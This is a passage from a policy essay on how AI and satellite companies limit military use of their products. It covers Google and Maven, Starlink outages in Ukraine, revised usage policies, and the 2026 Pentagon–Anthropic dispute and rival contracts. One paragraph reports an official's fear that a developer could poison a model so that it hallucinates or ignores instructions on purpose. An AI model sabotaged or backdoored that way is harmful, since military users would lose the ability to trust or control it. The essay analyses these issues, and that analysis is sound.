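Palantir took over Google's role, and Maven grew from a tool for sorting video into a system that helps to find and rank targets. In February 2024 US forces used it to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and by May 2025 it had over 20,000 users. Google staff had rightly suspected that "non-offensive" would not describe the programme for long, but their protest did not stop the programme. Google has since returned to military work. It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in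 July 2025, and in May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among the companies that would supply AI for classified networks, while some of its staff protested again.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could act much faster in Ukraine because it ran the service the army was using. Starlink, its satellite internet network, began working there in February 2022, within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Troops soon relied on it to talk to commanders, fly drones and aim artillery.

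People often confuse two incidents from September 2022. The better known one concerns Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk claimed that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports that Musk denied this, replying that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything".

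Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage all the way to Crimea, and that Musk refused their request to enable it. In a second post, which KRDO quotes, Isaacson added that by Musk's account the policy was already in place and Musk only reaffirmed it that night. However, a Washington Post correction, reproduced in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, says that Musk had already "disabled" coverage within 100 km of the coast, which suggests that there had once been some. The corrected accounts still agree that he did not cut a working connection during the attack. Musk said he refused because SpaceX would otherwise have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023).

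In the other, more serious incident, Musk ordered a shutdown around 30 September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection and artillery units could not aim properly. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the outage, although Ukraine later recaptured the town.

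SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The outage is better established than the order. Two named witnesses described losing the connection in southern Ukraine, one for several hours and the other for several days. The three people who described the order are anonymous. Reuters could not establish what prompted the order or exactly how far the outage extended.

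SpaceX has acknowledged a third set of limits. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, its president, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent this. SpaceX said the restricted uses included drone attacks.

These decisions gave SpaceX different degrees of influence over the fighting. If a supplier refuses a sale, the buyer can look for another supplier before the battle. In the Crimean case, Ukraine planned an operation around coverage it did not have and learned of the limit too late. At Kherson, if Reuters' sources are right, SpaceX cut off a service that soldiers were using, and they had no chance to replace it. Hegseth's complaint about a private veto over operations fits Kherson far better than it fits a contract clause.

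Musk reportedly feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, and some senior US officials shared that fear. But a good reason for a decision does not settle who should make it. If the US government thought the offensive too dangerous, it could have pressed Ukraine to slow down, and elected officials would have been accountable for the result.

Governments have since tried to reduce this dependence. *Elon Musk's Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny* (Dennis and Tiron, 2023) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee looked into the Crimean decision. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for coverage in Ukraine, on terms it did not disclose. Poland, which bought about half of Ukraine's terminals, uses several satellite systems itself so that it can switch if one fails. In Italy, a person familiar with President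 Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that the country needed assurances "that we can't be shut down".

An AI company that hosts its own model could cut off a customer in the same way. OpenAI serves the Pentagon only through the cloud, so its position is closer to SpaceX's than Anthropic's is.

### From bans to exceptions

AI companies meanwhile wrote limits on military use into their usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make these policies legally binding by including them in terms of service or copyright licences. Customers have to comply, but the developer can usually change the policy at any time.

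OpenAI removed the explicit ban on military use from its usage policy on 10 January 2024. The policy had prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, including by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change, which OpenAI had not announced.

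OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy. It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a spokesperson told Verdict that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work. The ambiguity was real, but OpenAI could have resolved it with an exception for cyber defence. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised compliance with the law over safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone might still let OpenAI support the command systems around them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and its own contract with the Pentagon followed in 2026.

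Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect on 15 September 2023, prohibited designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also barred businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications". The policy made no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies, but Anthropic never had a general ban on military customers.

The next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June 2024 and kept the ban on battlefield management. Its weapons clause covered producing and modifying weapons but no longer expressly mentioned using them. More importantly, a new clause let Anthropic agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced the revision in May, discussed elections, privacy and children but not the clause on governmental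 customers.

Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of "potential military activities". Search listings date the announcement to 26 June 2024. Anthropic kept its bans on the design or use of weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Late in 2024 the Pentagon began to integrate Claude into Maven, the programme that Google had left. By October 2025 Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

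Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers before it relaxes a rule for a government agency, including the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and the "degree of independent and democratic oversight" it is under. The oversight criterion is a sensible precaution for a company that might sell to many governments. When the agency is American, the criterion means that a supplier is assessing how well Congress and the courts supervise the executive.

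Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* has become more explicit about weapons. The latest version, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, forbids developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and still bars battlefield management. It also still allows Anthropic to negotiate other terms with governments, so an outsider cannot tell from the policy what a particular agency may do with Claude.

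Meta's written rule was stricter but harder to enforce. The licence for Llama 2, the model it released in July 2023, prohibited "military, warfare" and espionage uses, but anyone who downloaded the model could run it without Meta's knowledge. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an earlier Llama model for military use, which Meta called unauthorised. Three days later Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Until then, the ban had in practice restricted only militaries that respected the licence.

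Google kept its 2018 principles for longer, though its staff were losing influence. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not. On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. In its new principles Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but does not rule out any category of military work. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

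No legislature or court required any of these changes, and none could easily have prevented them. The early bans were real limits while they lasted, but the public could not rely on them because the companies that made them could withdraw them.

### Who can overrule management

A company's board of directors can dismiss the chief executive and reverse his decisions. Shareholders usually elect the board, which gives it a strong reason to care about revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to give some of this power to people with other priorities.

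OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public little further explanation.

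Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. Google's employees had also threatened to leave, but they did so to restrain management, not to reinstate a chief executive whom the board had tried to restrain.

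OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can also order the company to hold back a model. The nonprofit formally still had much of its old authority at the start of 2026, but nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule decisions they had helped to make.

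Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In 2023 it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing proportion of the board. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. According to Anthropic, this gave the trust's appointees a majority.

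The trustees cannot themselves veto a Pentagon contract or a model release, but they can choose directors who might do so or might replace Amodei. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees select their own successors, so the public has no more say in who they are than in who runs Anthropic.

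## 2025 to 27 February 2026: the Pentagon demands all lawful uses

Anthropic was one of the AI companies that loosened their rules on military work. It was the only one of them supplying AI for classified systems when its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in February 2026, according to Metz (2026) in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. The Pentagon was therefore asking for new terms on a product it already used and could not quickly replace.

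### Claude Gov and the contract of July 2025

Claude first reached the armed forces through contractors such as Palantir, which built it into classified systems from 2024 and agreed to the usage policy Anthropic had written for this work. Anthropic then developed Claude Gov for national security agencies, which had asked for better handling of classified information, more skill in important languages and stronger analysis of cybersecurity data. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov as less likely than the commercial model to refuse requests about military operations, threats or classified documents.

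The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Under it, Anthropic was to identify promising uses for Claude and eventually design a prototype service. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar agreements with the same maximum value.

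Anthropic's two restrictions applied throughout, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk before the dispute. This suggests that Anthropic did not surprise the military with new limits. The Pentagon was still not obliged to accept the existing limits indefinitely, since a customer can reasonably want different terms once it depends on a product.

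### The demand becomes policy

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept all lawful uses. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon later extended this demand to every current and future deployment of Claude, which meant renegotiating terms already in force.

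Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, gave his account in The New American, a conservative magazine. He reviewed the existing contracts, some from the Biden administration, and concluded that Anthropic's terms were too restrictive for the Pentagon's missions. He said that over about three months officials put scenarios to the company, including missile defence and drone warfare, and that Anthropic sometimes offered narrow exceptions.

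Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in one of these conversations, in early December, Michael asked Dario Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Anthropic's models could help stop, and was outraged by his answer. Michael probably based his later claim that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception on this conversation. Anthropic disputes the Pentagon's version.

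The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. When a supplier bans a category of use and grants exceptions one at a time, the customer has to ask for each exception unless the contract already includes it. By 25 February Anthropic was saying publicly that the military could use its models for missile defence, according to an NBC News headline cited in the company's complaint. That permission would have covered Michael's missile scenario, but not scenarios that neither side had foreseen.

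Anthropic eventually agreed to give up most of its other limits, but not its two restrictions.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). He added that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The rule covered every supplier, and he did not name Anthropic.

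This general rule is among the better parts of the Pentagon's case. The civilian head of a department openly stated what it would buy, and the Pentagon pushed four leading AI companies to accept the same term, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). But Hegseth's memorandum set no penalty for companies that declined those terms, and its deadline fell more than four months after the one he eventually gave Anthropic.

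Hegseth also wanted to remove limits inside the Pentagon. He called for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He judged moving too slowly riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not behave quite as its makers and users intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers", and ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

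### The emails and the raid in Venezuela

The holidays and Amodei's illness in December had slowed the talks, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January, hoping to hear that Anthropic had revised its position. Amodei replied the next day with a detailed defence of the same guardrails.

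The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael replying that the guardrails were "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also refused to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. He had a practical point, because software that finds a missile launcher so that troops can take cover can also find it for an air strike. Anthropic's restriction depended instead on whether a human took part in selecting and attacking the target.

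Michael held shares in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, according to financial disclosures cited by The Next Web. This weakens the argument that a public official was a more disinterested judge of the terms than a company. It doesn't prove that the shares influenced him, however, and the demand for all lawful uses applied to xAI too.

The two sides also disagreed about Claude's reported use in January, when US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Gioino (2026), in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand*, wrote that Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about this use and that its $200 million contract was now in doubt. Albergotti traced the story to an inquiry Anthropic made to Palantir after the raid. Anthropic denied expressing concern.

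Michael later told the California court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had spoken to a software contractor and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court did not identify the operation, but its description closely matches the reports about Venezuela. The evidence did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

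Michael himself described the use as clearly permitted under the existing terms, so the raid did not test either restriction. The Pentagon's worry is still understandable, because a supplier that asks about a secret operation afterwards might ask before the next one, and a commander would not want to wait for the answer. Even so, asking about an operation falls far short of vetoing it.

### The case each side made

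Pentagon officials argued that commanders cannot make plans that depend on a supplier's permission. Forces that train with a model and take it to war need to know that they can still use it when something unexpected happens. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" have unclear limits, and someone has to decide what they cover. According to an anonymous source familiar with the talks, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael argued that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say.

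On this view, the law already sets the limits. Elected officials make it, courts interpret it, and voters who find it too loose can press for a change. Voters have no similar way to change Anthropic's usage policy. A standard clause would also give every supplier the same terms, so a commander would not need to know which company's model a particular system used.

The argument about permission would be stronger if Anthropic could enforce its restrictions during an operation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had built the two limits into Claude as well as its contracts, but the California court found that the limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual. Claude's training might still lead it to refuse a request, but the Pentagon could look for such refusals when testing each version before approval. If commanders broke the terms in an emergency, a legal dispute would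 probably follow.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction, and for weapons the reason was reliability. A language model samples each answer from a range of probable ones, so the same question can get two different responses, and some will be wrong but confidently worded. Unlike an error in a draft report, an attack on the wrong target cannot be corrected. Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

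Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called partly autonomous weapons vital to democracies and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

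Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Congress wrote the existing rules before software could automatically combine scattered records into detailed profiles of huge numbers of people. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

The reliability argument rests on what a developer knows best, but it should weaken as models improve, and Anthropic would then have to lift the ban or find another reason for it. The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can build more complete profiles. It also depends less on technical expertise. Anthropic can explain what its model makes possible, but how much surveillance a democracy should tolerate is a political question on which the company's opinion has no special standing. Anthropic can more easily defend its right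 to refuse to supply the tool than any claim to decide that question for others.

Amodei accepted this limit, at least in part, when he wrote that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's prerogative.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Under a contract for all lawful uses, the Pentagon still could not use the model to plan a deliberate attack on civilians or to help wiretap Americans without a warrant where the law requires one. But these acts are already illegal, so the clause protects people only as far as the law in each area does.

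That protection is limited for bought data, because the government maintains that its agencies need no warrant to buy it. Amodei noted that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy problem and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. The Pentagon could answer that Congress has not passed a ban, though a stalled bill is weak evidence that the public approves of the purchases. The emails show that Amodei told Michael during the talks that all lawful uses would include some domestic surveillance, because US law permits it.

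**Analyzing lawfully collected data** raises a separate problem, even if an agency never buys data. Surveillance law mainly regulates how the government obtains information. Intelligence agencies have rules on searching and keeping data about Americans, but there are far fewer rules on what an agency may infer by combining records it already holds.

Until recently, the cost of labour limited surveillance where the law did not. Suppose an analyst needs a full working day to build a profile of one person from location, purchase and browsing records. At 250 working days a year, profiling a million people would occupy 4,000 analysts for a year. No agency would spend that much on people it had no reason to suspect. If a model can build each profile in a minute, the agency can afford to profile everyone in the database. Holding each record remains lawful, so a clause that permits all lawful uses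 would not prevent this.

The rules on **autonomous weapons** are the easiest to change because, beyond the law of war, they rest mainly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. If Hegseth relaxed the directive, the Pentagon would in effect loosen its own limits under a contract for all lawful uses, and the supplier would have no chance to renegotiate.

The January memorandum makes this a practical worry. Hegseth gave a board the authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and the testing and review requirements in Directive 3000.09 are not statutory. He did not mention the directive, which has its own procedure for waivers, but he ordered officials to bring all existing guidance on AI into line with the memorandum. A use that broke the directive might not even count as unlawful under the contract, since an official can violate department policy without violating a statute.

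In all three areas, the Pentagon's own lawyers will be the first to decide what the law means, often in secret and about uses that the supplier cannot see. A court might eventually disagree, but only if someone with the right to sue finds out. *What the Anthropic Lawsuit Means for the Future of AI in Warfare* quotes an expert who accuses the Pentagon of "exploiting legal gray areas". The problem can arise without the bad faith this phrase implies, because honest government lawyers usually read an unclear statute in their client's favour, and under an all-lawful-uses clause their reading determines how the product may be used.

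### The ultimatum

By mid-February the argument was public. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled repression, and Hegseth had said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the exchange of legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Around the same time, a Pentagon source told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price".

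Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to sabotage. He said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. At the time, the Pentagon had no other supplier on classified systems.

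Hegseth then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

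The threat to use the Act is well established. Besides Heck's account, Anthropic quotes a senior Pentagon official who told NBC News that Hegseth would make sure the Act was "invoked on Anthropic". The same official said Hegseth would also label the company a supply chain risk, which made it sound as if he would do both rather than one or the other.

Amodei called them "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The California court later drew a similar inference. But a government can need a product and distrust its supplier, and it may distrust the supplier more because it needs the product. If the danger was that Anthropic might withdraw a model the armed forces relied on, either replacing the company or compelling it to deliver would reduce that danger.

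The reply fails for the danger that the government went on to allege. Section 3252 concerns sabotage and subversion. Fortune (2026) reported that in early March Michael described on a podcast his fear that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate on purpose or to ignore instructions. An official who seriously suspected a company of this would not want to force it to keep supplying models for classified networks, because compulsion would give a resentful developer both a motive and an opportunity for sabotage. The two threats are consistent as ways of putting pressure on Anthropic, but not as responses to a suspected saboteur.

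### 26 and 27 February

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). Officials responded by calling him a liar with a "God-complex" who was willing to put the nation's safety at risk.

The two sides disagree about what the Pentagon offered as talks continued. Michael said the Pentagon had made concessions and was open to more discussion before the deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said the offers conceded nothing meaningful and pointed out that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell was still publicly insisting on all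 lawful use.

The last obstacle seems to have been data on Americans. The Pentagon reportedly agreed to remove some wording Anthropic objected to, but on the Friday afternoon Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data, which could include search histories, location records and card payments. Circlo, a secondary source, reports that officials asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". These details appear to come largely from Anthropic's side. If they are right, Michael had made concessions, but Amodei could still truthfully say that they did not matter, because the phrase officials wanted deleted covered the practice that worried him most.

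At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used it heavily six months to phase it out. If Anthropic was not helpful during that time, he wrote, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

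Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man cited a statute or invoked the Defense Production Act. The formal designation, with its legal basis, followed in March.

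Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". The Constitution does not entitle the Pentagon to a supplier on whatever terms it chooses, and a contract term that forbids a lawful use does not conflict with it. Trump had a stronger case when he wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, because a customer can stop buying. Hegseth's order went much further because it restricted whom other companies could trade with.

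Agencies that had no part in the argument over weapons quickly restricted the use of Anthropic's models. That Friday the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended them on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff from using Claude. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down an internal request to use it. The Pentagon, which had started the dispute, moved more slowly, and its forces were still using Claude in the war against Iran a week later.

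## February to November 2026: the terms other companies accepted and how staff responded

The Pentagon had started lining up replacements before its deadline for Anthropic expired. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that a senior official was confident OpenAI and Google would accept all lawful use on both classified and unclassified systems, but people familiar with the talks were less sure. An OpenAI spokesperson said that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, which OpenAI had eight days later.

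Elon Musk's xAI was the first to reach an agreement. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported it on 23 February, the day before Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had raised no such concerns. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Google signed two months later. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon said all eight had agreed to support "lawful operational use", the South China Morning Post reported. Some of the eight are better known for cloud services or chips than for frontier models, and most have published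 no terms.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI has published more of its contract than any of the other companies. It says that three red lines guide its Pentagon work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a social credit system. The contract's terms are narrower. The clause on high-stakes decisions, for example, applies only where existing law or policy already requires a human to approve the decision.

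The original surveillance clause had the same weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which were the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and the presidential order on intelligence. An agency that followed those rules could say its monitoring was constrained.

The amendment of 2 March was a real improvement, partly because it recorded that the Pentagon "understands" the clause to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans. With that reading in writing, the Pentagon will find it harder to adopt a narrower one later.

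The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The last obstacle in their talks was reportedly the analysis of bulk data on Americans, yet three days after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon accepted wording from OpenAI that ruled out surveillance with purchased data. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem, and found that the company had answered mostly through posts on X by executives and researchers. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. One possible explanation is that the ban barely restricted the Pentagon, since the amended contract does not cover its intelligence agencies, which have the most use for such data. Another is that by then the dispute was more about Anthropic than about the clause.

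OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible for technical control, because OpenAI hosts the model itself. But the published clauses do not mention OpenAI's safety stack. The closest reference is to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which could just as well mean the Pentagon's. If a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon considered lawful, the published text would not settle which side was in breach.

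OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

### What OpenAI's July principles change

On 8 July, Hegseth's deadline for "any lawful use" clauses, OpenAI published principles for national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the principles cover the company's existing Pentagon contract. OpenAI brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give an independent judgment, and it held listening sessions with staff.

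OpenAI begins its principles by conceding much of the Pentagon's democratic argument. It writes that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and that OpenAI "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". It then lists uses it will not support. The two positions are compatible as long as the list only describes what OpenAI will supply, and Amodei defended his own restrictions on the same grounds.

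The principles on weapons are looser than OpenAI's summaries of them. They rule out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". But appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other limits on the system. A drone that hunts tanks inside a fixed area for two hours might meet that standard, even though the Pentagon would class it as fully autonomous.

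OpenAI's announcement the same day still described the contract as allowing "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", and called that consistent with the principles. The two statements are compatible only if "autonomous weapons" means weapons without appropriate human judgment. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still repeated the simpler version, reporting that OpenAI bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons and attributing the ban to the July principles.

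The principles do not "categorically" disallow targeting, but they include a promise of heightened scrutiny for systems that automate large parts of it. They also do not distinguish offensive operations from defensive ones, because the same capability can serve both. Emil Michael had made that argument to Amodei in January.

The surveillance rule is stronger in one respect than anything in the contract, because it bans using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. It would therefore prohibit using AI to compile a list of demonstrators in order to punish them, even if some law authorised the search. Otherwise the rule mainly targets "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so what it prohibits again depends largely on what the government itself has authorised.

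These are OpenAI's principles, however, and the Pentagon has not signed them. OpenAI can narrow, suspend or end a partnership that conflicts with them. It expects its decisions on particular contracts to build up a body of "case law", but it promises to share those precedents only inside the company. Courts publish their precedents so that people can check whether judges treat like cases alike, but outsiders will not be able to check OpenAI's decisions this way. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, a later OpenAI post, argues that official overseers with "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed, and that OpenAI's principles make helping those overseers a priority.

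### Google, xAI and the terms nobody has published

Google has not published its contract, but The Information, a technology news site, obtained some of the wording, and other outlets have quoted it. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google amended an existing agreement with the Pentagon and gave the Pentagon API access, which lets Pentagon software send requests directly to Google's Gemini models.

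The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes in full the one sentence that sets out exclusions. Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, a term that covers choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", and the Pentagon "should not" use it that way. The contract also says that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of violating this same principle.

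Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own. According to The Next Web, Google cannot see users' prompts or Gemini's responses on networks cut off from the internet. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight.

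Google still turns down some weapons work. After advancing in a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to command drone swarms by voice, it withdrew on 11 February. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg pointed to an internal ethics review. Such a review works when there is a specific project to judge, but under a contract for general access, the Pentagon chooses the projects after Google has signed and need not tell Google what they are.

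Very little is public about xAI's terms. Axios reported that xAI accepted the all-lawful-use standard, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, wrote that it reportedly did so without reservation. Musk has placed no reported limit on how American forces may use Grok, though in 2022 he refused to extend Starlink coverage for a Ukrainian attack.

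| Supplier | Permitted uses | Named exclusions | Who interprets them | Technical controls the company keeps | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Those its government usage policy allowed | Mass surveillance of Americans; fully autonomous weapons | Both parties, then a court | Trained refusals only | An ordinary contract claim |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Deliberate domestic surveillance, including with bought data; weapons and high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human | The Pentagon first, though OpenAI can run its own checks | Cloud hosting, classifiers, cleared staff | Termination |
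| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" occur without appropriate human oversight | The Pentagon | Safety settings, which it adjusts on request | None reported, and no veto |
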